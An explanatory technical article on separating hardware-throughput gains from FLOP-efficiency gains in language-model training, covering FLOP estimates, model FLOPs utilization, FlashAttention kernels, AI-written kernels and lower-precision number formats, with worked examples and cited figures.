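# Hardware-throughput gains and FLOP-efficiency gains in accounting for AI progress

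## What separates computing faster from needing less computation?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are numbers that the network multiplies with its input, and training adjusts them to improve its predictions. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of one. At every position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures the model's error, and it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually followed. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest phase of training, uses a very large body of general text, now often trillions of tokens.

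Nearly all the work of training a model is arithmetic. One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOPs are a count of operations, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as training uses more operations. So it makes sense to ask how many FLOPs a given recipe needs to reach a given loss, at least for one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens. A recipe is whatever shapes the learning itself: the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters), the data, and the balance between model size and amount of data.

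A training run can get cheaper because the hardware performs more operations per second or because the training recipe needs fewer operations to reach the same loss. The distinction matters to forecasters because chips improve through manufacturing and investment while recipes improve through research, so the two may improve at different rates. It also matters to regulators because European Union rules attach duties to FLOP counts. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the thresholds are 10^23 FLOP for presuming that a model is general-purpose and 10^25 for presuming that it poses systemic risk. A better recipe can keep a model under a threshold without reducing its capability, while a faster chip only makes the threshold cheaper to reach.

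### How many operations a run needs

The usual estimate for a language model is

FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues count 6 FLOPs per parameter for every token of training text. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, adding 4 more.

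The rule holds for dense models, where every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes through only a few of many sub-networks. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of training runs, and its methods page, *Estimation*, counts only the parameters in the parts each token uses for these models.

The rule also leaves out the core of attention, the step where the model compares each token with the others in its context. That step has no parameters of its own, and the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the context. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it, counting 6N + 12LHQT operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H × Q the width of the network and T the context length. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, 96 layers, a width of 12,288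 and a context of 2,048 tokens, the extra term adds less than 3%. It matters more for small models with long contexts. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it adds about 8% at 2,048 tokens, but at 32,768 tokens it is larger than the 6N term. Estimates that use the rule for long-context training will therefore be too low, unless the training setup limits how far attention reaches. In the setup described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model attends only within a document, and attention came to about 2% of the total.

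### From operations to hours

A chip's speed depends on whether it stores and multiplies numbers in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser but raises the peak speed, because there is less data to move and the multiplying circuits are smaller. NVIDIA's product page for its H100 chip lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for the common 16-bit format BF16 and double that, 3,958, for 8-bit. Both figures assume that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a pattern the chip can skip. Ordinary training doesn't have those zeros, so the usable 16-bit peak is about 989 teraFLOP/s. A quoted peak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number format and whether the figure assumes those zeros.

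With that settled, the time a run takes is

time = F / (n × P × U)

F is the number of FLOPs needed to reach the target loss, n is the number of chips, P is the peak throughput of one chip at the chosen precision, and U is the model FLOPs utilization (MFU). MFU is the useful FLOP/s a run gets from its chips divided by their peak FLOP/s. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts typical values for large distributed runs at 30 to 50%.

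The same identity, solved for F, is a standard way to estimate how much compute went into a model. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe it alongside the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, but let developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. In one of their examples, 370,000 hours on H100 chips at 989 teraFLOP/s and an assumed 50% utilization come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs. The 50% is a guess, and the estimate is proportional to it, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture whenever the details are public.

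### What utilization counts

The choice between MFU and a related measure, hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), affects whether some gains count as computing faster or as needing less computation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. For a large model, these take more memory than the chips have. A common remedy is to discard most of them and recompute them when needed. HFU counts every operation the chip executes, including the recomputation, while MFU counts only the operations the model mathematically requires, regardless of the software implementation.

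Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, report that full recomputation added 30 to 40% to the running time of their models at NVIDIA. They instead spread the stored activations over more chips and recomputed only those that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. For a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100 chips, this raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 42.1% to 54.2% and made training 29% faster.

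This improvement would not have shown up in HFU. Full recomputation adds one forward pass, which raises the count from 6 to 8 FLOPs per parameter and token, so an MFU of 42.1% corresponds to an HFU of about 56%. After the change, HFU was about 55%. The chips were about as busy as before but repeated less work. Since F in the identity excludes repeated operations, F is unchanged and the whole improvement appears in U. Under the European Commission's rules, developers likewise need not count recomputed activations toward their training compute.

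MFU also has a weakness, because it depends on which peak is used in the denominator. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit and in several 4-bit versions on the same type of chip. The 16-bit version processed 18,800 tokens per second per chip, for an MFU of about 44%. One 4-bit version reached 37,200 tokens per second and an MFU of 86.3%, but Hu measured both against the 16-bit peak. Against a peak four times as high, which is roughly what such chips offer in 4-bit, the same 4-bit run would have an MFU of about 22%. Only the achieved throughput, P × U, is a fact about the machine. How it is split between P and U is a convention, and the identity works as long as both use the same precision.

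For the same reason, a low MFU doesn't necessarily mean slow training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% on NVIDIA's B300 chip, less than half of what Korthikanti and colleagues got on the A100 in 2022. But the B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, against 312 for the A100, so each B300 delivered about 470 useful teraFLOP/s, compared with about 170 for each A100. The models were very different, so the ratio of 2.8 doesn't cleanly measure how much better the chip is. Beam's MFU also falls to 18% when averaged over all executed steps, because the run was slow to warm up after restarts. That average is closer to what the time identity requires.

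### Cost, and who gets the credit

Let r be the price of one chip for one second. The bill is the number of chips times the time times r, and the number of chips cancels:

cost = F × r / (P × U)

Doubling the number of chips halves the time and leaves the cost unchanged, provided that utilization holds. Utilization usually falls slightly, because more chips have more data to exchange. When Korthikanti and colleagues went from 280 chips to 2,240, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) fell from 56.0% to 54.2%.

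The ratio P / r is the number of peak operations a dollar buys. Studies of hardware more often report price-performance, the FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price at a stated precision. If r is the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, ignoring power and buildings, then P / r equals price-performance multiplied by that life in seconds.

Each kind of gain changes different terms. A chip gain raises P or lowers r. A systems gain raises U through software changes on the same chips. A well-known example is FlashAttention, a program that fuses the steps of attention so that less data travels to and from memory. Chip gains and systems gains are both throughput gains, because they raise P × U or make it cheaper. A FLOP-efficiency gain lowers F. Moving an existing chip to a lower-precision format is hard to classify, because it raises P without a new chip, tends to lower U, and may raise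 F if the rounding errors hurt learning.

Since the terms multiply, their logarithms add:

log(old cost / new cost) = log(F old / F new) + log(r old / r new) + log(P new / P old) + log(U new / U old)

For time, log(n new / n old) replaces the term with r. Dividing each term by the total gives that factor's share of the credit, whatever the base of the logarithm. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) does this for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It estimates that the transformer contributed a factor of 7.2 to a total FLOP-efficiency gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years. The transformer's share is therefore log 7.2 / log 20,000, or about 20%.

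Such shares are quite uncertain. The 95% interval around the 7.2 runs from 3.3 to 45.7, which would put the share anywhere from 12% to 39% even if the total were certain. The 20% is also a share of the gains in F alone, so it doesn't measure improvements in chips.

### A single run, worked through

Training a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 = 5.88 × 10^22 FLOPs. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (close to an H100), delivers 4 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s at 40% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), so the run takes 147,000 seconds, or 40.8 hours.

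Next the developer switches to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles peak throughput but lowers MFU to 30%. For simplicity, we assume the loss is unaffected. The developer then finds a recipe that reduces the FLOPs needed by a factor of 1.3.

| Run | FLOPs needed | Peak per chip (FLOP/s) | MFU | Useful FLOP/s, all chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.88 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^15 | 40% | 4 × 10^17 | 40.8 hours |
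| 8-bit | 5.88 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^15 | 30% | 6 × 10^17 | 27.2 hours |
| 8-bit, better recipe | 4.52 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^15 | 30% | 6 × 10^17 | 20.9 hours |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill goes from about $82,000 to $54,000 and then to $42,000.

MFU fell by a quarter in the second row while training got 1.5 times faster, so someone who judged the software by MFU alone would call the switch a step back. The drop is realistic, since parts of the network usually stay in 16-bit and don't speed up. *LLMQ* (2025), which presents software for training on consumer graphics cards, counts 39.2 billion 8-bit operations and 3.9 billion 16-bit operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. Doubling the speed of the 8-bit part alone would make the whole at most 1.83 times as fast, and converting numbers between formats reduces that gain. The measured speed-up was about 50% for sufficiently large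 models, the same as in the example. The assumption about loss also has some support. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens with emulated 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.5% of the 16-bit version in perplexity, a measure computed from the loss.

The 8-bit switch gives a 1.5× speed-up and the recipe gives 1.3×, for a total of 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95×. In logarithms, the switch accounts for 61% of the total speed-up and the recipe for 39%, regardless of which comes first. Their shares of the hours saved depend on the order. The switch saves 13.6 of the 19.9 hours (68%) if it comes first, but only 10.5 hours (53%) if it comes after the recipe.

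Shares of credit can still look odd if they are split too finely. Splitting the effect of the 8-bit switch into its two terms gives the doubled peak throughput 104% of the credit and utilization minus 43%. The arithmetic is correct, but both terms changed because of one decision, so crediting the chip maker for the first and blaming the software team for the second would misdescribe what happened.

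### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The 1.3 in the example is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate it. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the improvement, using the same compute C for each. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to perform as well as the improved model. The gain is C′ / C.

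"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" uses compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for improvements measured on unrelated tests, and applies it mostly to techniques that come after pretraining. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on some tests. The paper estimates that GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is above 20. On other tests the gain was smaller. A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies only to a particular measure of performance. Pretraining studies mostly use loss because it is less narrow than a test of arithmetic.

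An efficiency gain can also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C / f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it displaced, and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times more compute to reach one loss level and 29 times more to reach a lower one. Because this gain is scale-dependent, a single multiplier describes it only at a particular scale.

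Effective compute combines both kinds of gain by multiplying the physical training FLOPs by the FLOP-efficiency gain over some reference method. An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter describes it as a larger compute budget that the developer has "in effect", and includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Throughput gains contribute through the physical FLOPs. Epoch AI breaks down the growth in physical FLOPs for leading models since 2018 into cluster size, computing power per chip and run length, which are n, P and time in the identity above.

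In the worked example, the developer used both improvements to finish sooner. If the developer had instead kept the cluster busy for the original 40.8 hours, the 8-bit chips would have carried out 8.82 × 10^22 physical FLOPs, 1.5 times the original number. With the better recipe, and if the factor of 1.3 still holds at the larger scale, those FLOPs would achieve as much as 1.15 × 10^23 FLOPs of the old method, which is 1.95 times the original effective compute for the same rental bill.

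## How do fused kernels and memory optimizations speed up training without reducing the arithmetic?

Systems gains raise utilization, the U in time = F / (n × P × U). Engineers have raised it largely by moving less data, sometimes while doing slightly more arithmetic.

### When data movement sets the speed

An accelerator chip has several kinds of memory, and the faster kinds are smaller. *FlashAttention*, by Dao, Fu and colleagues, reports that NVIDIA's A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which delivers 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second. The A100 also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory in each of its 108 processing blocks, about 20 megabytes in total, which delivers around 19 terabytes per second. A kernel, the program that runs an operation on the chip, loads its inputs from main memory, computes, and writes the result back.

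The number of FLOPs an operation performs per byte it moves is its arithmetic intensity. The roofline rule uses it to give an upper limit on speed:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 2.0 terabytes per second, so it can do at most 156 FLOPs in the time it takes to move one byte. An operation that needs fewer FLOPs per byte is memory-bound, meaning data movement limits its speed, while one that needs more is compute-bound, meaning arithmetic limits its speed.

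Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOPs. If each matrix crosses the memory link only once, the operation moves 6n² bytes in a 16-bit format, so its intensity is n/3 FLOPs per byte. For n = 4,096, that is about 1,365, far above the threshold. Adding the same two matrices takes only one FLOP for every 6 bytes moved, so memory bandwidth limits an A100 to about 0.33 teraFLOP/s, or 0.1% of its peak, however the code is written.

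A transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, with many small steps, like the addition, between them. These small steps contribute almost nothing to F but can take much of the time.

### What fusion saves

Suppose a network scales a matrix, adds a constant to each column, and then applies a simple function to every entry. Three separate kernels would each read the whole matrix from main memory and write it back. A fused kernel reads each entry once, carries out all three steps on the chip, and writes the result once. Fusion leaves the number of FLOPs unchanged but cuts the matrix transfers from six to two, so the sequence can run up to three times as fast.

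Compilers can do much of this fusion automatically. Fusion helps less in training, as Dao and colleagues point out, because the backward pass needs many of the intermediate values, so the kernel must still write them to memory. Recomputing those values during the backward pass avoids the writes.

### FlashAttention, step by step

Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads. Each head starts from three matrices, Q, K and V, with one row per token and d columns, where d is usually 64 or 128. For a context of N tokens, the head computes

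S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

The softmax replaces each score in a row with its exponential, then divides each exponential by their sum. S and P have N² entries each. With N = 8,192 and d = 128, S takes 134 megabytes per head in a 16-bit format, while Q takes about 2 megabytes. A standard implementation writes S to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes P, and reads P again to compute O.

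FlashAttention produces the same O without putting S or P in main memory. It combines tiling, a running softmax and recomputation.

In tiling, the kernel loads a block of K and V into on-chip memory and works through Q block by block. For each pair of blocks, it computes the matching tile of S, uses it, and discards it.

The softmax requires a sum over a whole row of scores, but a tile contains only part of a row. Exponentials of large scores also overflow, so implementations first subtract the largest score in the row. The kernel therefore computes a running softmax, keeping two numbers per row, the largest score so far (m) and the sum so far of e^(score − m) (ℓ). If a new tile has a larger maximum m′, the kernel multiplies the old sum and the partial output by e^(m − m′) before adding the new terms.

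If the first tile has scores 1 and 3, then m = 3 and ℓ = e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. If the next tile has a score of 5, m becomes 5 and ℓ becomes 1.135 × e⁻² + 1 = 1.154. Computing e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + 1 directly gives the same answer.

The backward pass uses S and P again. FlashAttention stores only O and the row statistics, and recomputes each tile of S and P from Q and K on the chip. This adds a fifth matrix multiplication to the four already in the backward pass, but it takes less time than fetching stored copies of S and P would.

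### How much traffic this avoids

Let M be the number of values that fit in on-chip memory. Standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers to and from main memory. Dao and colleagues proved that FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M. Each block of K and V fills a fixed share of on-chip memory, so there are about Nd/M blocks. Each block requires a pass over the Nd numbers in Q, which brings the total to about N²d²/M.

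Both bounds grow with the square of the context length. The saving is a factor of about M/d², ignoring constants. If on-chip memory holds 50,000 16-bit numbers (100 kilobytes), that factor is about 12 for d = 64 but only about 3 for d = 128.

They also proved that no exact method can do better by more than a constant factor across all values of M between d and Nd, though one could still do better at a particular memory size. When M is close to Nd, the bound shrinks to Nd, and any method has to move that many numbers just to read its inputs.

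The original paper compared the two implementations on an A100, running the forward and backward passes with 1,024 tokens, 16 heads, d = 64 and a batch of 64:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GFLOPs) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 35.3 | 4.4 |
| Runtime (ms) | 35.1 | 11.7 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention, but moved an eighth as much data and finished in a third of the time. The reported FLOP counts look too low for the batch size used. Standard attention's six matrix multiplications should come to about 820 GFLOPs, and FlashAttention's seven to about 960. The ratio between them, which is what matters here, is similar either way.

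As with Korthikanti and colleagues' selective recomputation, the whole gain is in U. Consistent with this, a small GPT-2 model reached the same perplexity, 18.2, in 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software and 9.5 days with Hugging Face's. The speed-up was therefore 1.7× over Megatron-LM and 3.5× over Hugging Face. On BERT-large, training time fell only from 20.0 minutes with NVIDIA's record-setting code to 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention.

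### Later versions for faster chips

The first version of FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40% of an A100's peak throughput, while good matrix-multiplication kernels reach 80 to 90% (Stanford CRFM, *FlashAttention-2*, 2023). Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, spread long sequences over more of the chip and cut the arithmetic outside matrix multiplications. An A100 performs that arithmetic at a sixteenth of the speed of matrix multiplication.

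The next version, *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), overlaps attention's exponentials with its matrix multiplications. An H100 can do 989 trillion matrix-multiplication FLOPs per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, about 256 times fewer. With a head dimension of 128, attention needs 512 of those FLOPs for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix multiplications. To overlap them, one group of threads computes its softmax while another uses the matrix units. In an ablation, combining overlap within each group with separate threads for loading data gave 661 teraFLOP/s, compared with 570 to 582 for either technique alone.

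The imbalance grew with NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues note in *FlashAttention-4* that the B200 doubled matrix-multiplication throughput in each processing block from 4,096 to 8,192 FLOPs per clock, while exponentials stayed at 16 per clock and on-chip memory reads at 128 bytes per clock. For a typical forward tile, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials now take 2,048 clock cycles each. FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, and rescales the running softmax only when the maximum has risen a lot. In the backward pass, the bottleneck is on-chip memory access, which takes 3,328 cycles per tile in a simple design, compared with 2,560 for the matrix multiplications.

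Under the roofline rule, the threshold for main memory is about 295 FLOPs per byte on the H100 and about 281 on the B200, given the 8 terabytes per second that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists for the B200. Main memory bandwidth therefore kept pace with arithmetic throughput between these two chips. On-chip memory bandwidth fell behind, and its threshold doubled from 32 to 64 FLOPs per byte.

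*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presents the newest kernel, which in some settings replaces the running maximum with a fixed number and so needs no rescaling.

| Kernel | Chip | 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | Best measured (teraFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 312 | 124 | 40% |
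| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 989 | 335 | 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |
| Stashuk and colleagues | B200 | 2,250 | 1,787 | 79% |

These figures are best cases, usually measured on long sequences. Kernel benchmarks also count the multiplication recomputed in the backward pass as useful work, while MFU excludes it.

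The last row overstates the newest kernel's gain for language models. Its forward pass was 13% faster than FlashAttention-4's when every token attends to every other. Language models use causal attention, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. With causal attention, the new kernel's forward pass was 1.5% slower, and its forward and backward passes together were 3.1% faster. The new kernel is also less accurate. In the worst case without causal masking, the relative error in one gradient was 1.5%, against 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. If errors like that slowed learning, a higher F would offset part of the throughput gain. The accuracy checks used random inputs, so they don't show whether the errors slow learning.

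A faster attention kernel speeds up a whole training run more when contexts are longer. Dao trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100s. With 2,000-token contexts, FlashAttention-2 raised throughput from 149 to 205 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 1.4×. With 8,000-token contexts, it raised throughput from 80 to 225, or 2.8×, for an MFU of 72%. The 72% counts all of the attention arithmetic, though causal masking makes about half of it unnecessary. If the model had the same shape as the GPT-3 model of this size (32 layers, width 2,560), counting only the needed half would give an MFU of about 60%.

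### Recomputation and communication in large runs

Large models face the same tradeoff between memory and arithmetic in every layer. Full recomputation executes 8 FLOPs for every 6 useful ones, which caps MFU at 75%. FlashAttention, like selective recomputation, helps avoid this extra arithmetic because it never stores the largest activations. Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention* (2023) reports training models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 8,000-token sequences at 56% MFU, without further recomputation.

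Training runs that use many chips also lose time to coordination. Developers can give each chip different data, split each matrix across chips, or assign successive layers to successive chips in a pipeline. A pipeline leaves some chips idle while it fills and drains. With p stages and m small batches per step, each chip in the basic schedule is idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time, which is 18% for 8 stages and 32 small batches.

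All three methods require chips to exchange data, and good software overlaps the exchange with computation, for instance by sending the gradients of later layers while the chip works on earlier ones. The exchange adds no time only if the computation lasts longer. A faster chip shortens the computation, so if the network connecting the chips stays the same, exchanges that used to add no time begin to slow training.

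### Has utilization risen?

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, which introduced MFU, reports 46% for PaLM and 21% for GPT-3. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 38 to 43% for the largest model, depending on cluster size and context length. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 (37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining) imply about 35% of the 16-bit peak, although much of the run used 8-bit arithmetic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering in much smaller models, reports 56%.

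| Run | Year | Chips | MFU | Useful teraFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 21% | 27 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 127 |
| Korthikanti and colleagues, test runs | 2022 | 2,240 A100 | 54% | 169 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 380–430 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 35% | 343 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | H100 | 56% | 558 |
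| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 B300 | 21% | 470 |

MFU roughly doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM and has shown no upward trend since. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because developers differ on whether to count attention and whether to include slow periods, but no plausible correction would make the later values rise steadily. From GPT-3 to Llama 3, useful throughput per chip grew about 15-fold. Peak throughput contributed a factor of 8 and utilization a factor of 1.9, so utilization accounts for about a quarter of the growth on a log scale. Nearly all of the utilization gain came by 2022.

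Systems work has continued to speed up attention as chips have changed. FlashAttention-2 reached 73% of an A100's peak throughput but only about 35% of an H100's. Reaching 75% on the H100 took a redesign, FlashAttention-3.

Attention became 3.2 times as fast between the best A100 result and the best H100 result. Utilization barely changed, so splitting the gain into P and U attributes nearly all of it to the chip. But Shah and colleagues measured a forward-pass speed-up of 1.5 to 2.0× on the H100 from the new software alone, which is roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gain in logarithms. The comparison can't be made this way for Blackwell because the H100's matrix instructions don't run on it, as Zadouri and colleagues note.

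MFU can therefore stay flat despite large systems gains, if those gains are offsetting the difficulty of keeping faster chips supplied with data. It is less certain how far this holds for whole training runs, because attention is only one part of the work and a proper test would require running a 2022 training system on a 2026 cluster.

Cluster size alone seems to explain little. Korthikanti and colleagues lost little MFU when they scaled up, and Llama 3's MFU fell only about 2 percentage points when its cluster doubled to 16,384 chips. Changes in the models probably matter more. Beam activates only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so its chips do little arithmetic relative to the parameters they store and the data they exchange. Developers choose such designs to lower F, which may be worth a lower U.

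Long contexts lower the reported figure further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 13.7% for a later training phase with 32,000-token contexts and 7.7% with 512,000. The 7.7% probably understates how busy the chips were, because the report's count of operations leaves out the core of attention, which can be a large share of the work at such lengths.

MFU also excludes time when no training happens. Beam's pretraining run recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days, and only 77% of that time went into steps that the final model kept. Combined with the 18% average MFU, this gives roughly 14% of peak over the whole period, including 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other purposes. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection, the company that built Beam, relaunched the run with a set of infrastructure fixes, and the productive share rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. This 1.26× systems gain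 is about as large as many kernel improvements, but it doesn't change steady-state MFU.

### The ceiling, and what lies outside it

Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a run at 40% can speed up by at most a factor of 2.5 on the same chips at the same precision. The practical limit is lower. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 teraFLOP/s as the fastest matrix multiplication achievable on an H100, about 80% of the specified peak. Its own runs reached 70% of that rate, so they could speed up by at most a factor of 1.4.

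Attention kernels come even closer to keeping the matrix units fully busy. In one profile by Stashuk and colleagues, the matrix units were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing every idle cycle would have raised throughput by only 3.7%. Yet their fastest result is 79% of the nominal peak. The remaining gap is probably due to clock speed, because the specified peak assumes about 1,850 megahertz and a chip at its power limit may run slower.

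Reductions in F have no comparable ceiling. The estimated 20,000-fold gain in FLOP efficiency over nine years is far larger than any gain that higher utilization could produce on one chip.

This ceiling applies to each chip separately, though. When a new generation raises P and existing software doesn't speed up in proportion, U falls and there is room to improve again. FlashAttention started at 40% of the A100's peak, which left room for a gain of at most 2.5× on that chip. Version 2 gained about 1.9× on the A100 and version 3 gained up to 2.0× on the next chip, for a combined gain of about 3.7×. Cumulative systems gains can therefore keep growing as long as chips keep getting faster, even if MFU never rises.

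Some memory savings don't fit this accounting because the older method couldn't run at all, so there is no baseline speed to compare against. FlashAttention's memory use grows linearly with context length instead of quadratically. In tests on a 40-gigabyte A100, it handled 64,000 tokens, while nearly all the alternatives ran out of memory earlier. On Path-X, a test that feeds in an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and asks whether a path connects two points, earlier transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than chance. A transformer using FlashAttention reached 61.4% accuracy.

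Faster training can also lead to a better model. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a context four times as long as Megatron-LM's, yet training finished sooner and perplexity was 0.7 lower. The kernel did not change the arithmetic of attention, but its speed made it practical to train with a longer context and so reach a lower loss.

### Kernels written by AI systems

Writing these kernels takes rare expertise, and each new chip needs new kernels, so developers now use AI systems for the work. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test programs, had made a matrix-multiplication kernel for training its Gemini models 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the run, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that.

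*AVO* (2026) uses AI agents to search for better attention kernels on Blackwell, where FlashAttention-4 is already highly optimized and further progress takes deep hardware knowledge and repeated profiling. Human engineers are also improving these kernels. FlashAttention-4's developers say in a blog post of the same name that the newest version of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, performs about as well as their kernel after adopting many of the same techniques. An AI-written kernel that beats last year's best may therefore be only slightly faster than those already publicly available.

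Code that experts have not yet tuned so heavily may have more room for improvement. *ForgeTrain* (2026) covers entire training frameworks written by AI for the H100 and for Ascend chips. On Ascend, one improvement, a fused kernel for calculating the loss, raised MFU by a larger fraction on a 130-million-parameter model than a similar fusion would on the 500-million-parameter model used for the H100.

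## Is lower-precision training a hardware gain or an algorithmic one?

Lower precision raises a chip's peak throughput, whereas better software can only bring utilization closer to 100% of that peak. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, can do four to six times as many operations per second in 4-bit as in 16-bit. The extra speed is useful only if the model still learns from coarser numbers, and most steps from 32 bits down to 4 required new training methods to make that possible.

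### Range and resolution

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits and mantissa bits. The exponent bits encode a power of two, so the number of exponent bits determines the format's range, from the smallest magnitude to the largest. The mantissa bits specify a point between that power of two and the next, so the number of mantissa bits determines the format's resolution.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next value |
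|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but lower resolution. FP16 has finer resolution than BF16 but a much smaller range. FP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

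Halving the bits per number halves memory traffic and can roughly double peak throughput, because a multiplier circuit's size grows roughly with the square of the mantissa length. A matrix multiplication that was compute-bound stays compute-bound, because its FLOPs per byte double along with the chip's threshold for being compute-bound.

Halving the precision does not always double peak throughput, though, because chip designers choose how much throughput to provide at each precision. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists 8-bit arithmetic at twice the 16-bit rate on both the GB200 and the GB300, but 4-bit arithmetic at four times the 16-bit rate on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

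### From 32 bits to 16

In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) showed how to train in FP16 without losing accuracy. Recent chips at the time ran 16-bit arithmetic two to eight times as fast as 32-bit. NVIDIA's Volta generation also introduced Tensor Cores, units that multiply FP16 matrices and can add the products in FP32. Some networks lost accuracy without FP32 addition, so the hardware helped preserve accuracy as well as increase speed.

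The training method had to supply two more things. One was a master copy of the model's weights in FP32. Suppose a weight equals 1 and each training step should add 0.0003. The next FP16 value above 1 is about 1.001, so the sum rounds back to 1 and the weight never moves. With a master copy, the updates accumulate in FP32, and the software rounds a fresh FP16 copy for each forward and backward pass. A Mandarin speech model trained without the master copy lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms.

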